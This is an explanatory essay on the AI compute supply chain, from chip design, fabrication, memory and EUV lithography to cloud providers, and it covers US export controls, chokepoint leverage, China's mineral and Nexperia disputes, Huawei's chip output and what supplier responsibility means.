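# The AI compute supply chain and who is responsible for what it makes possible

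## What AI compute is and who produces it

Compute is the processing power that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. A long chain of firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and elsewhere produces them. Models also need data and algorithms, the procedures by which they learn from the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and finished models, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. This is a large part of why governments that want to influence AI have focused on chips.

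The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation done, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the compute this takes with a simple rule:

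training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Of the six operations per parameter, two make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four work out the correction. Leading developers now seldom disclose the figures needed for this calculation, but Meta published them for Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below peak speed. If they reach 40% of it, training takes about 70 days.

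Running a trained model to get answers, called inference, needs only two operations per parameter for each token, so a single answer takes little compute. But a developer may run many copies at once for millions of users. By the same arithmetic, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Training and inference use much the same hardware, so a shortage of chips limits both how widely a company can offer a model and how large a model it can train.

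### From the developer back to the chip designer

The developer of a model supplies the algorithms, data and engineers, and the result is a file of trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese ones. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use rather than own them, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI hardware.

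Cloud providers buy servers, electricity and cooling equipment and rent out computing on demand or under multi-year contracts. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services took 26% of that, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). These shares are at best a rough guide to AI compute, because they include ordinary business computing. AI services make up only about a third of the market, according to the Synergy estimate in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

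Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who produces AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. Smaller companies, called neoclouds, rent out AI computing and little else. The largest, CoreWeave, has 2% of the whole cloud market. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) estimates that neoclouds together had revenue of more than $25 billion in 2025.

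How fast a cloud provider can grow depends mostly on electricity. A large data centre typically takes one to three years to build. In 2024 xAI said it had turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, but few operators have an empty building and a power supply available. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey of the whole chain by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that industry told the UK's competition authority that reliable power is not always available where operators want to build. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded by buying stakes in energy suppliers or signing long-term contracts with them. Some of the money goes into restarting nuclear plants.

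Server builders assemble AI chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, network links and cooling parts into finished racks that a data centre can plug in. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, do most of this work, and several may contribute to a single rack. Helios, for example, is a rack that holds 72 AI chips from the designer AMD. According to analysts at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, whose forecasts appear in UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026), Inventec makes its processor modules, Wistron makes its AI chip modules, and Wiwynn and the American firm Sanmina assemble the whole rack. Google relies mainly on another North American assembler, Celestica. When Celestica lacks capacity, Taiwanese rivals take the extra orders, and the analysts expect Foxconn to join them in the second half of 2027, building no more than a tenth of Google's complete servers for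 that year. Assembly is about the easiest stage to expand, because a new line takes months and a customer can move its orders elsewhere.

A chip designer uses years of engineering work, specialised software and ready-made circuit blocks that it licenses from others to produce a layout. It then pays a factory to make the chip and sells the result. The OECD puts the cost of a design in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The dominant AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for video games and which performs many calculations at the same time. It competes mainly with chips that large technology companies design for their own AI work, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Broadcom, which designs chips to order for other companies, helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips.

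Nvidia leads this stage, but the size of its lead depends heavily on what you count. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had over 80% of GPUs for AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts its share at over 60%, based on estimates from January 2026 that include TPUs, Trainium and other custom chips and measure computing capacity instead of sales. DIGITIMES counts individual chips and expects Nvidia's share to fall to 33.1% in 2027, as the worldwide total grows from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million. It had just cut half a million Nvidia GPUs from that forecast because of new US export rules. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan has the lowest figure, 28%, reported in Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). He counts the electrical capacity in deals that the big AI laboratories have announced for 2026 and after.

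Of these figures, capacity is the most useful for determining who makes AI capabilities possible, because chips vary widely in computing power. In Epoch AI's tables, one of Google's TPU v5e chips from 2023 does about a fifth of the work of an H100. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amounted to two million H100s, or about two and a half each. All such figures have wide margins of error because, as Epoch AI notes, most companies do not disclose exact sales. Cembalest's number is based on plans, which can be delayed.

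### Why Nvidia owns no factories

Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, an arrangement called "fabless" (a fab is a chip factory). The main reason is the cost of a fab. Intel, which both designs and makes chips, began large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after an investment of $32 billion, according to the OECD. Spread over five years, that is $6.4 billion a year, whether or not the machines are in use. One designer's orders rise and fall with each product, but a foundry, which makes chips for many designers, can fill the gaps with orders from others.

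Timing also discourages chip designers from owning fabs. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips every year, but a fab takes several years to build, so a designer would have to pay for its own fab long before knowing which chips it would make. Designers also need a manufacturer they can trust with their designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, sells no chips of its own, so customers can share their designs without helping a competitor. Samsung and Intel have more difficulty offering that assurance because they sell their own chips as well as making chips for others.

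Nvidia keeps gross margins above 70% under this arrangement. In exchange it can ship no more chips than its suppliers have room to make.

### Memory, packaging, fabrication and tools

A fast processor is of little use if its data arrives slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also South Korean, at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the order among the three can change quickly. The Chinese company CXMT already has 10% of the market for DRAM, the broad family of working memory that includes HBM, but it does not appear in Counterpoint's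 HBM figures.

New memory plants take two years or more to go from groundbreaking to useful output, and memory makers have little spare capacity in the meantime. The overall DRAM market grew 385% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, amid what TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes as widespread memory shortages.

A packager then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. For ordinary chips, this is routine work for contractors such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. Packaging AI chips is delicate because the processor and several memory stacks must be placed side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work itself, using a process it calls CoWoS. By March 2026 it had raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). A packaging line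 is usually quicker to add than a fab, but it can still delay finished processors that no other line can package.

The foundry makes the processor itself. It builds circuits on blank discs of silicon, called wafers, in many hundreds of steps over roughly three months. TSMC had 75% of the foundry market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6% and China's SMIC 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter. IDC expects 44% for 2026, but it defines the market more broadly, including companies that make chips for themselves.

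All three figures understate TSMC's share of AI chip production because they also count chips for phones, cars and household goods. The OECD cites an estimate that TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC's leadership claimed in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips built to speed up AI calculations) use its technology. That share may have fallen since, as China's Huawei has grown as a designer of AI chips, some of which SMIC makes.

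Foundry capacity takes years to add. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. TrendForce reports that in the second quarter of 2026, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity in the two generations of technology used to make most AI processors. A plant begun today won't be ready by next year, so a designer that wants more chips by then mostly has to outbid other customers or wait longer than they do.

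Every advanced foundry depends on ASML, a Dutch company. Foundries use light to draw circuits on wafers, a process called lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Its two old rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, never sold one. ASML depends on specialist suppliers, above all the German optics maker Carl Zeiss, and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 at an average price of roughly €190 million, and foundries order them a year or more ahead.

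Lithography is one of many steps in making a chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Japanese companies are also prominent in materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make silicon wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

Design software is just as far back in the supply chain, but chip designers use it rather than factories. Engineers can't place tens of billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) programs to place them and check the result against the foundry's manufacturing rules. The OECD reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Arm hold more than 60% of the EDA market and 70% of the market for ready-made circuit blocks. Arm supplies the blocks, and the German company Siemens is the other large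 supplier of the software. Extra copies of a program cost almost nothing, so production capacity doesn't limit supply. But a competitor would need years to write equivalent software and adapt it to each foundry's processes.

### Companies at several stages at once

The largest companies work at more than one stage. Google designs TPUs, rents them out through its cloud business, and trains its Gemini models on them. At the end of 2025 it held more AI compute than any other company, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's own chips. It has recently started selling the chips too. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors that Google rents out TPUs in its own data centres, sells them to customers such as Anthropic for installation in their data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone (ServerNews, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента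 по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, 2026).

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have followed Google in designing their own chips, called Trainium, Maia and MTIA respectively. According to ServerNews, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI each control at least two of three things: chips, data-centre capacity and models. Cost is the obvious motive for custom chips, given Nvidia's margins. A company that constantly runs the same few kinds of calculation can also save electricity by leaving out features it does not need. But a custom chip pays for itself only at enormous volume. DIGITIMES' analysts say that Google orders enough chips through the designers Broadcom and MediaTek to reserve manufacturing and packaging capacity in Taiwan directly, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each struggle with design or supply.

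Developers have also been moving up the supply chain. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, now has 3% of the cloud market in Synergy's ranking, and Anthropic has 2%. Although Anthropic rents much of its own computing, it probably appears in the ranking because Synergy counts platform services, and Anthropic sells access to its models in that form. It trains and runs those models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, depending on the task.

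Investments and purchase agreements link companies at different stages of the supply chain, even where they have separate owners. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner. A year later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia hardware. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy AMD chips with a total power draw of six gigawatts. Instead of investing in OpenAI, AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the deployment proceeds. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and promised to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Even ASML, which supplies machines to chipmakers, owns part of the French AI developer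 Mistral.

These deals give a seller more to lose by turning a customer away. Any supplier that does so forgoes a sale, but one that also owns shares in the customer, or has guaranteed its revenue, loses on the investment too. On the other hand, an investor usually learns more about a customer's plans than an ordinary vendor would.

### How US law measures and controls chips

American regulators needed a way to say which chips are powerful enough to matter, and they settled on total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

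TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a designer from raising the score by quoting speeds for less precise numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, but its score is still 15,832. In October 2023 the US government set its main threshold for AI chips at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 is just above the threshold at 4,992, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, scores 2,368.

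By this measure an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, and Epoch AI uses the same ratio when it adds up the world's compute. But the measure leaves out memory. The H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does, which helps when running a finished model, so the ratio understates how well the H20 does that job.

Export controls give the threshold legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR determine which goods, software and technology need a licence before anyone may send them out of the United States, move them between foreign countries or, in some cases, transfer them to a new user within the same country. They also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A licence permits a particular transaction. The applicant describes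 the product, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. For advanced AI chips, BIS applies a headquarters test in addition to considering the shipment's destination. The test covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A seller may therefore need a licence to supply the Tokyo subsidiary of a Beijing company with chips that a Japanese firm in Tokyo could buy without one.

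## What gives a company or a state leverage over the chain

An export control accomplishes little if the buyer can get the same thing from someone else. It works through leverage, the ability to change what others can do by withholding something they need or setting conditions on it. A supplier with leverage may never have to refuse anyone. *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (Teleamazonas, 2026) reports Nvidia's November 2026 announcement that neoclouds outside the United States must use a tool that checks the identity and location of their chips. A neocloud that can't find enough chips elsewhere will probably agree to use it.

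Market share is an unreliable guide to leverage, because it reflects what buyers chose, while leverage depends on what they could do if the supplier turned them away. Carl Zeiss sells no EUV machines, yet ASML could not build one without Zeiss optics. Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By November 2025 it had almost none, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) notes, partly because Beijing had forbidden China's biggest technology companies to buy Nvidia's chips.

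A shortage also gives suppliers leverage, but only until new capacity opens. Memory makers can charge a great deal in 2026 because they have little to spare. Once their new plants are running, a customer who dislikes Micron's terms can go to Samsung. Leverage lasts longer at a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers, so hard to replace, that withholding supply stops those downstream. Even then, someone must be able to cut off the supply. Three rival memory makers have no reason to boycott a customer together, and competition law would probably punish them if they tried, but a government with authority over all three can order a boycott.

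A rough measure of a supplier's leverage is what the buyer would lose each month after a cutoff, multiplied by the number of months it would need to find a replacement. Whether the threat of a cutoff is credible depends on how much the supplier would lose by not selling.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good means of governing AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties, a finished model high only on concentration, and data, algorithms and talent high on none.

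Large data centres can be detected. A site for frontier training can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. But it acknowledges that an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run there. Individual chips are much easier to hide. US authorities suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly received about $4 billion of Nvidia technology, of secretly sending AI chips to China, according to wallstreet-online's *Senatsausschuss lädt Handelsminister und Ex-Nvidia-Chef vor* (2026).

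A chip is excludable because whoever has it can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed. The power to exclude goes with the chip, so Nvidia can refuse a customer before a sale, but afterwards the customer decides who uses the hardware. A cloud provider keeps its chips, so it can cut off a tenant at any time.

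Total operations per second are easy to estimate from the number of chips and their speed, but this measure leaves out memory, as the H20 showed. The same problem arises when comparing Nvidia and Huawei. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950 series performs 15% as many 4-bit operations per second as Nvidia's B300, but the 950DT, the version with the faster memory, has half the B300's memory bandwidth.

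Concentration varies by stage, and Sastry and colleagues warn that it could change. They put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but its share of AI computing capacity is lower now that Google and Amazon make their own chips in volume. No such rival to ASML has appeared. Concentration is the property most directly tied to leverage, because a supplier gains little by refusing a buyer if ten others are willing to sell. Detecting and counting chips mostly helps a government check whether people are obeying a rule it already has the power to impose.

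### Cutting off and watching

Political scientists call governments' use of such positions "weaponised interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this leverage to how economic networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and companies save money by routing business through a few central hubs. Once everyone uses a hub, it is hard for any one user to leave, so the hub persists. The companies involved want only efficiency or market power, but a state with authority over the hub can then use it for coercion. The state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes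 through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate.

Having a hub on its soil is not enough to give a state authority over it. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment messages. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make SWIFT share information and exclude banks. On the internet, the United States could act alone to make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman therefore distinguish power over hubs from market size and from one country's dependence on another for a particular good.

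They tested the theory on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as a place where something similar seemed to be happening. The part about cutting off access applies well to chips. Watching is harder, because a bank sends a new message with every transfer, whereas a chip leaves the factory once. Licence applications give the US government a partial view. According to Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures* (2026), documents that a congressional committee released in November 2026 show that BIS had licensed sales of over 879,000 AI chips to Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, by May of that year. Such records identify buyers and quantities but contain little about what the buyers do later. Rented computing is closer to the banking case, because the customer's work runs on the provider's machines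 throughout.

### Companies with leverage and governments with leverage

ASML is the clearest case of a firm and a state holding different parts of the same power. As the only seller of EUV machines, ASML sets the price and the delivery date, but the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, decides whether a Chinese foundry may have one. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed one EUV machine for a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 after American objections, and ASML never delivered the machine. When the governments block a sale, ASML bears the loss. Neither government can build EUV machines itself, so their leverage lasts only as long as ASML stays ahead of any rival and within reach of their laws.

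EUV is a chokepoint for frontier chips, but a foundry without it can still make advanced chips of an older standard, so the lack of EUV slows China more than it stops it. China's SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips.

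Memory makers profit from the shortage of HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, but the US government has the power to make it a chokepoint for China. An American chip designer can buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron if it pays enough and waits. A Chinese designer can't legally buy advanced HBM from any of them, because the United States tightened its export controls in December 2024. Chinese firms have since turned to the grey market, where HBM often costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' sources cited in Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026).

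Nvidia's leverage comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its chips. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite and retune its code for other hardware, and the result may not work. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from three makers. Nvidia's position is weaker than ASML's because developers can leave, though how hard that is depends on the quality of the software for the chips they switch to.

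The large cloud providers have even less leverage, at least individually. Amazon has about a quarter of the cloud market, but its rivals sell much the same service. During a shortage, a tenant that needs tens of thousands of chips may not find another provider with room, so a threat to cut it off would be serious in 2026 but less so once supply catches up. Anthropic has commitments with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which limits what any one of them could demand. A government that can regulate all the providers at once does not face this competition. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence before a data centre in any country supplies large amounts of AI computing to companies from restricted countries.

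### China's leverage over everyone else

China has a strong position in raw materials. It produces about 69% of the world's rare earths and has 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). It also supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey data cited in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). An AI processor is mostly silicon and needs little of either. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and rare-earth magnets drive precision motors, including those in chipmaking machines. A cut-off would therefore affect the equipment that powers and makes processors before the processors themselves.

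In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on any technology in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value. Like the American rules on foreign-made chips, these would have applied to foreign companies. US President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Later that month he met President Xi Jinping, and China suspended the new controls for a year. The law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States agreed in return to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended US export restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half-owned by companies on a US blacklist. Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is unclear exactly how much the mineral controls achieved, but China seems to have won a concession on export controls with a rule it never put into effect.

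Beijing can still threaten to restrict mineral exports. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and China still forbids sales to the US military, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

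The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, went further than threats. Nexperia made wafers in Europe and sent them to a plant in Dongguan for assembly and testing. That plant handled about 70% of its shipments, according to the head of its Chinese business in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company, citing economic security. Beijing suspended exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. ARY News' *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again* (2026) reports that the shortage disrupted car production worldwide. China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its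 intervention. Meanwhile, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters used its own leverage by stopping wafer shipments to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid.

Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but they gave leverage through the first factor in the multiplication above, because a carmaker that lacks one small part can't finish the car. The second factor, the time needed to find a replacement, was short. By March 2026 the Chinese unit was making several types of chip itself, on larger wafers than the parent produces in Europe, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). The Dutch side was spending about $300 million to have 90% of its capacity outside China by mid-2026, Wingtech's chairwoman says in The Business Times' *Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*. Both accounts come from the Chinese side, which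 has reasons to exaggerate its own recovery and the Dutch side's disloyalty.

The legal fight has outlasted the shortage. An Amsterdam court ordered an investigation in February 2026 and left Wingtech's voting rights with a court-appointed administrator, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. In November, Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China, Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the claim in a filing cited by Global Times in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

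### Whether leverage decays with use

When the two halves of Nexperia cut each other off, each gained a reason to manage without the other. Critics of chip export controls expect the same to happen with AI chips. They argue that denial raises demand for substitutes, that sales of those substitutes fund better ones, and that once these are good enough the buyer no longer depends on the original supplier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling chips to China ties it to American technology, while bans help competitors. He also stands to gain from the sales. Chinese state media make a similar case, and they have their own reasons for telling Washington that its controls are futile.

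The first premise has good support. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia, and Huawei can't meet all the demand even after steep price rises. But American denial is only part of the cause. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, and has since ordered companies away from Nvidia. American denial has also been partial. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper data-centre chips to China in a single quarter of 2026 before it stopped. Huawei's output still nearly doubled that year, which is some evidence against the view that selling American chips to China would hold back Huawei.

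Epoch AI estimates that output at 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 but added that Huawei was drawing on a stock of more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC. Much of the 2025 figure therefore reflects Huawei's stockpile.

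For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips. Huawei itself planned up to 1.6 million dies, including inventory, according to unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. If each finished chip takes two dies, as the 910C and the 950 series do, that plan comes to only about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI builds its own estimate from the memory Huawei could obtain:

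| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory | Likely origin of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, not HBM | China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | Foreign, smuggled |

About a third of the total depends on foreign HBM, and half uses no HBM. Even the 240,000 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, and that CXMT's latest version is reportedly still in an early trial run.

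These numbers reflect real progress, as the second premise requires. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend production needs at most 20,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier. CXMT's president attributes this partly to high prices in a worldwide memory shortage, so the controls explain only some of the growth, but CXMT can spend the money on HBM development whatever its source.

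Quality has improved more slowly. SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. J.P. Morgan, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC. The 950DT does roughly half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. At the price of over $37,000 that Reuters' sources gave in September, the ratio is more than six.

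Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the range. This comparison leaves out software, which would probably widen the gap in practice, and Huawei's skill at linking thousands of chips, which could narrow it.

The third premise, that dependence ends, is the weakest for now. Leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run finished models, Inc. Russia reports. Epoch AI's forecast also suggests that the dependence may shift from one supplier to another before it ends. Its comparison of Nvidia with a Huawei limited to Chinese-made HBM comes down to two factors:

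output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

On these figures, the ban on HBM loses most of its effect within two years as CXMT expands. Over the same period, the gap in what each chip can do with its memory more than triples, largely because TSMC's processes are ahead of what SMIC can make without EUV. Washington would then have less leverage through the memory makers and more through ASML and TSMC. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce in 2030 only 12% to 18% of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028. These are forecasts, and Huawei has since moved the launch of its next chip from late 2027 to the first quarter.

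A country can stop depending on Nvidia without matching it, as long as it has enough compute for its own purposes. A few per cent of Nvidia's output may be plenty for military software or for serving existing models, but it is probably not enough for training the largest models. Losing leverage over time also matters less to a government that uses controls to gain a few years' lead than to one that wants a permanent hold on a competitor.

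### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite the case of American satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate the failure. Members of Congress feared that their advice had also improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same licensing rules as weapons, for allied customers as well as for China. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began to sell satellites advertised as free of those parts, and China launched some of them on its own rockets. American manufacturers lost market share. In 2013 Congress allowed the government to relax the rules, though not for China.

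It is disputed how much of the loss the rules caused, because demand for satellites also slumped in the early 2000s when a telecommunications boom ended. The satellite case also resembles the chip case less than critics suggest. European companies already built comparable satellites in 1999, so others could supply what the United States restricted almost at once. No alternative supplier could do the same for EUV machines, and Huawei cannot yet do it for chips. The satellite rules also annoyed friendly buyers, whereas most of the chip controls target companies headquartered in China.

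The satellite precedent fits better where American conditions apply to third countries. A data-centre operator in Malaysia or the Gulf that has to accept location checks and limits on its customers has some reason to want a supplier that doesn't impose them, much as European satellite makers did. So far the alternative is Huawei, which can't make enough chips even for China.

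## What it means to be responsible for a capability someone else builds

A supplier with leverage can stop others from building something. Whether it is also responsible for what they build depends on what "responsible" means, and people who argue about chip companies use the word in at least four ways. Suppose a criminal group rents several thousand Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, trains a model that breaks into hospital computers, and holds the hospitals to ransom. Someone who calls a company in the supply chain responsible for this could mean any of the following:

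- The company helped to cause the attack.
- It could have prevented the attack.
- It had a legal duty, such as checking who the customer was or obtaining a licence.
- It deserves blame for the attack.

None of these implies the others. ASML helped cause the attack, because TSMC needed its machines to make the chips, but ASML could not have known about the group, let alone stopped it. BIS, the US export-control office, makes nothing the group used, yet it can prevent sales by refusing a licence. An exporter who forgets to apply for a required licence breaks the law even if the chips are used to forecast the weather. And a seller who supplies uncontrolled chips to a known fraudster may deserve blame without breaking any export rule.

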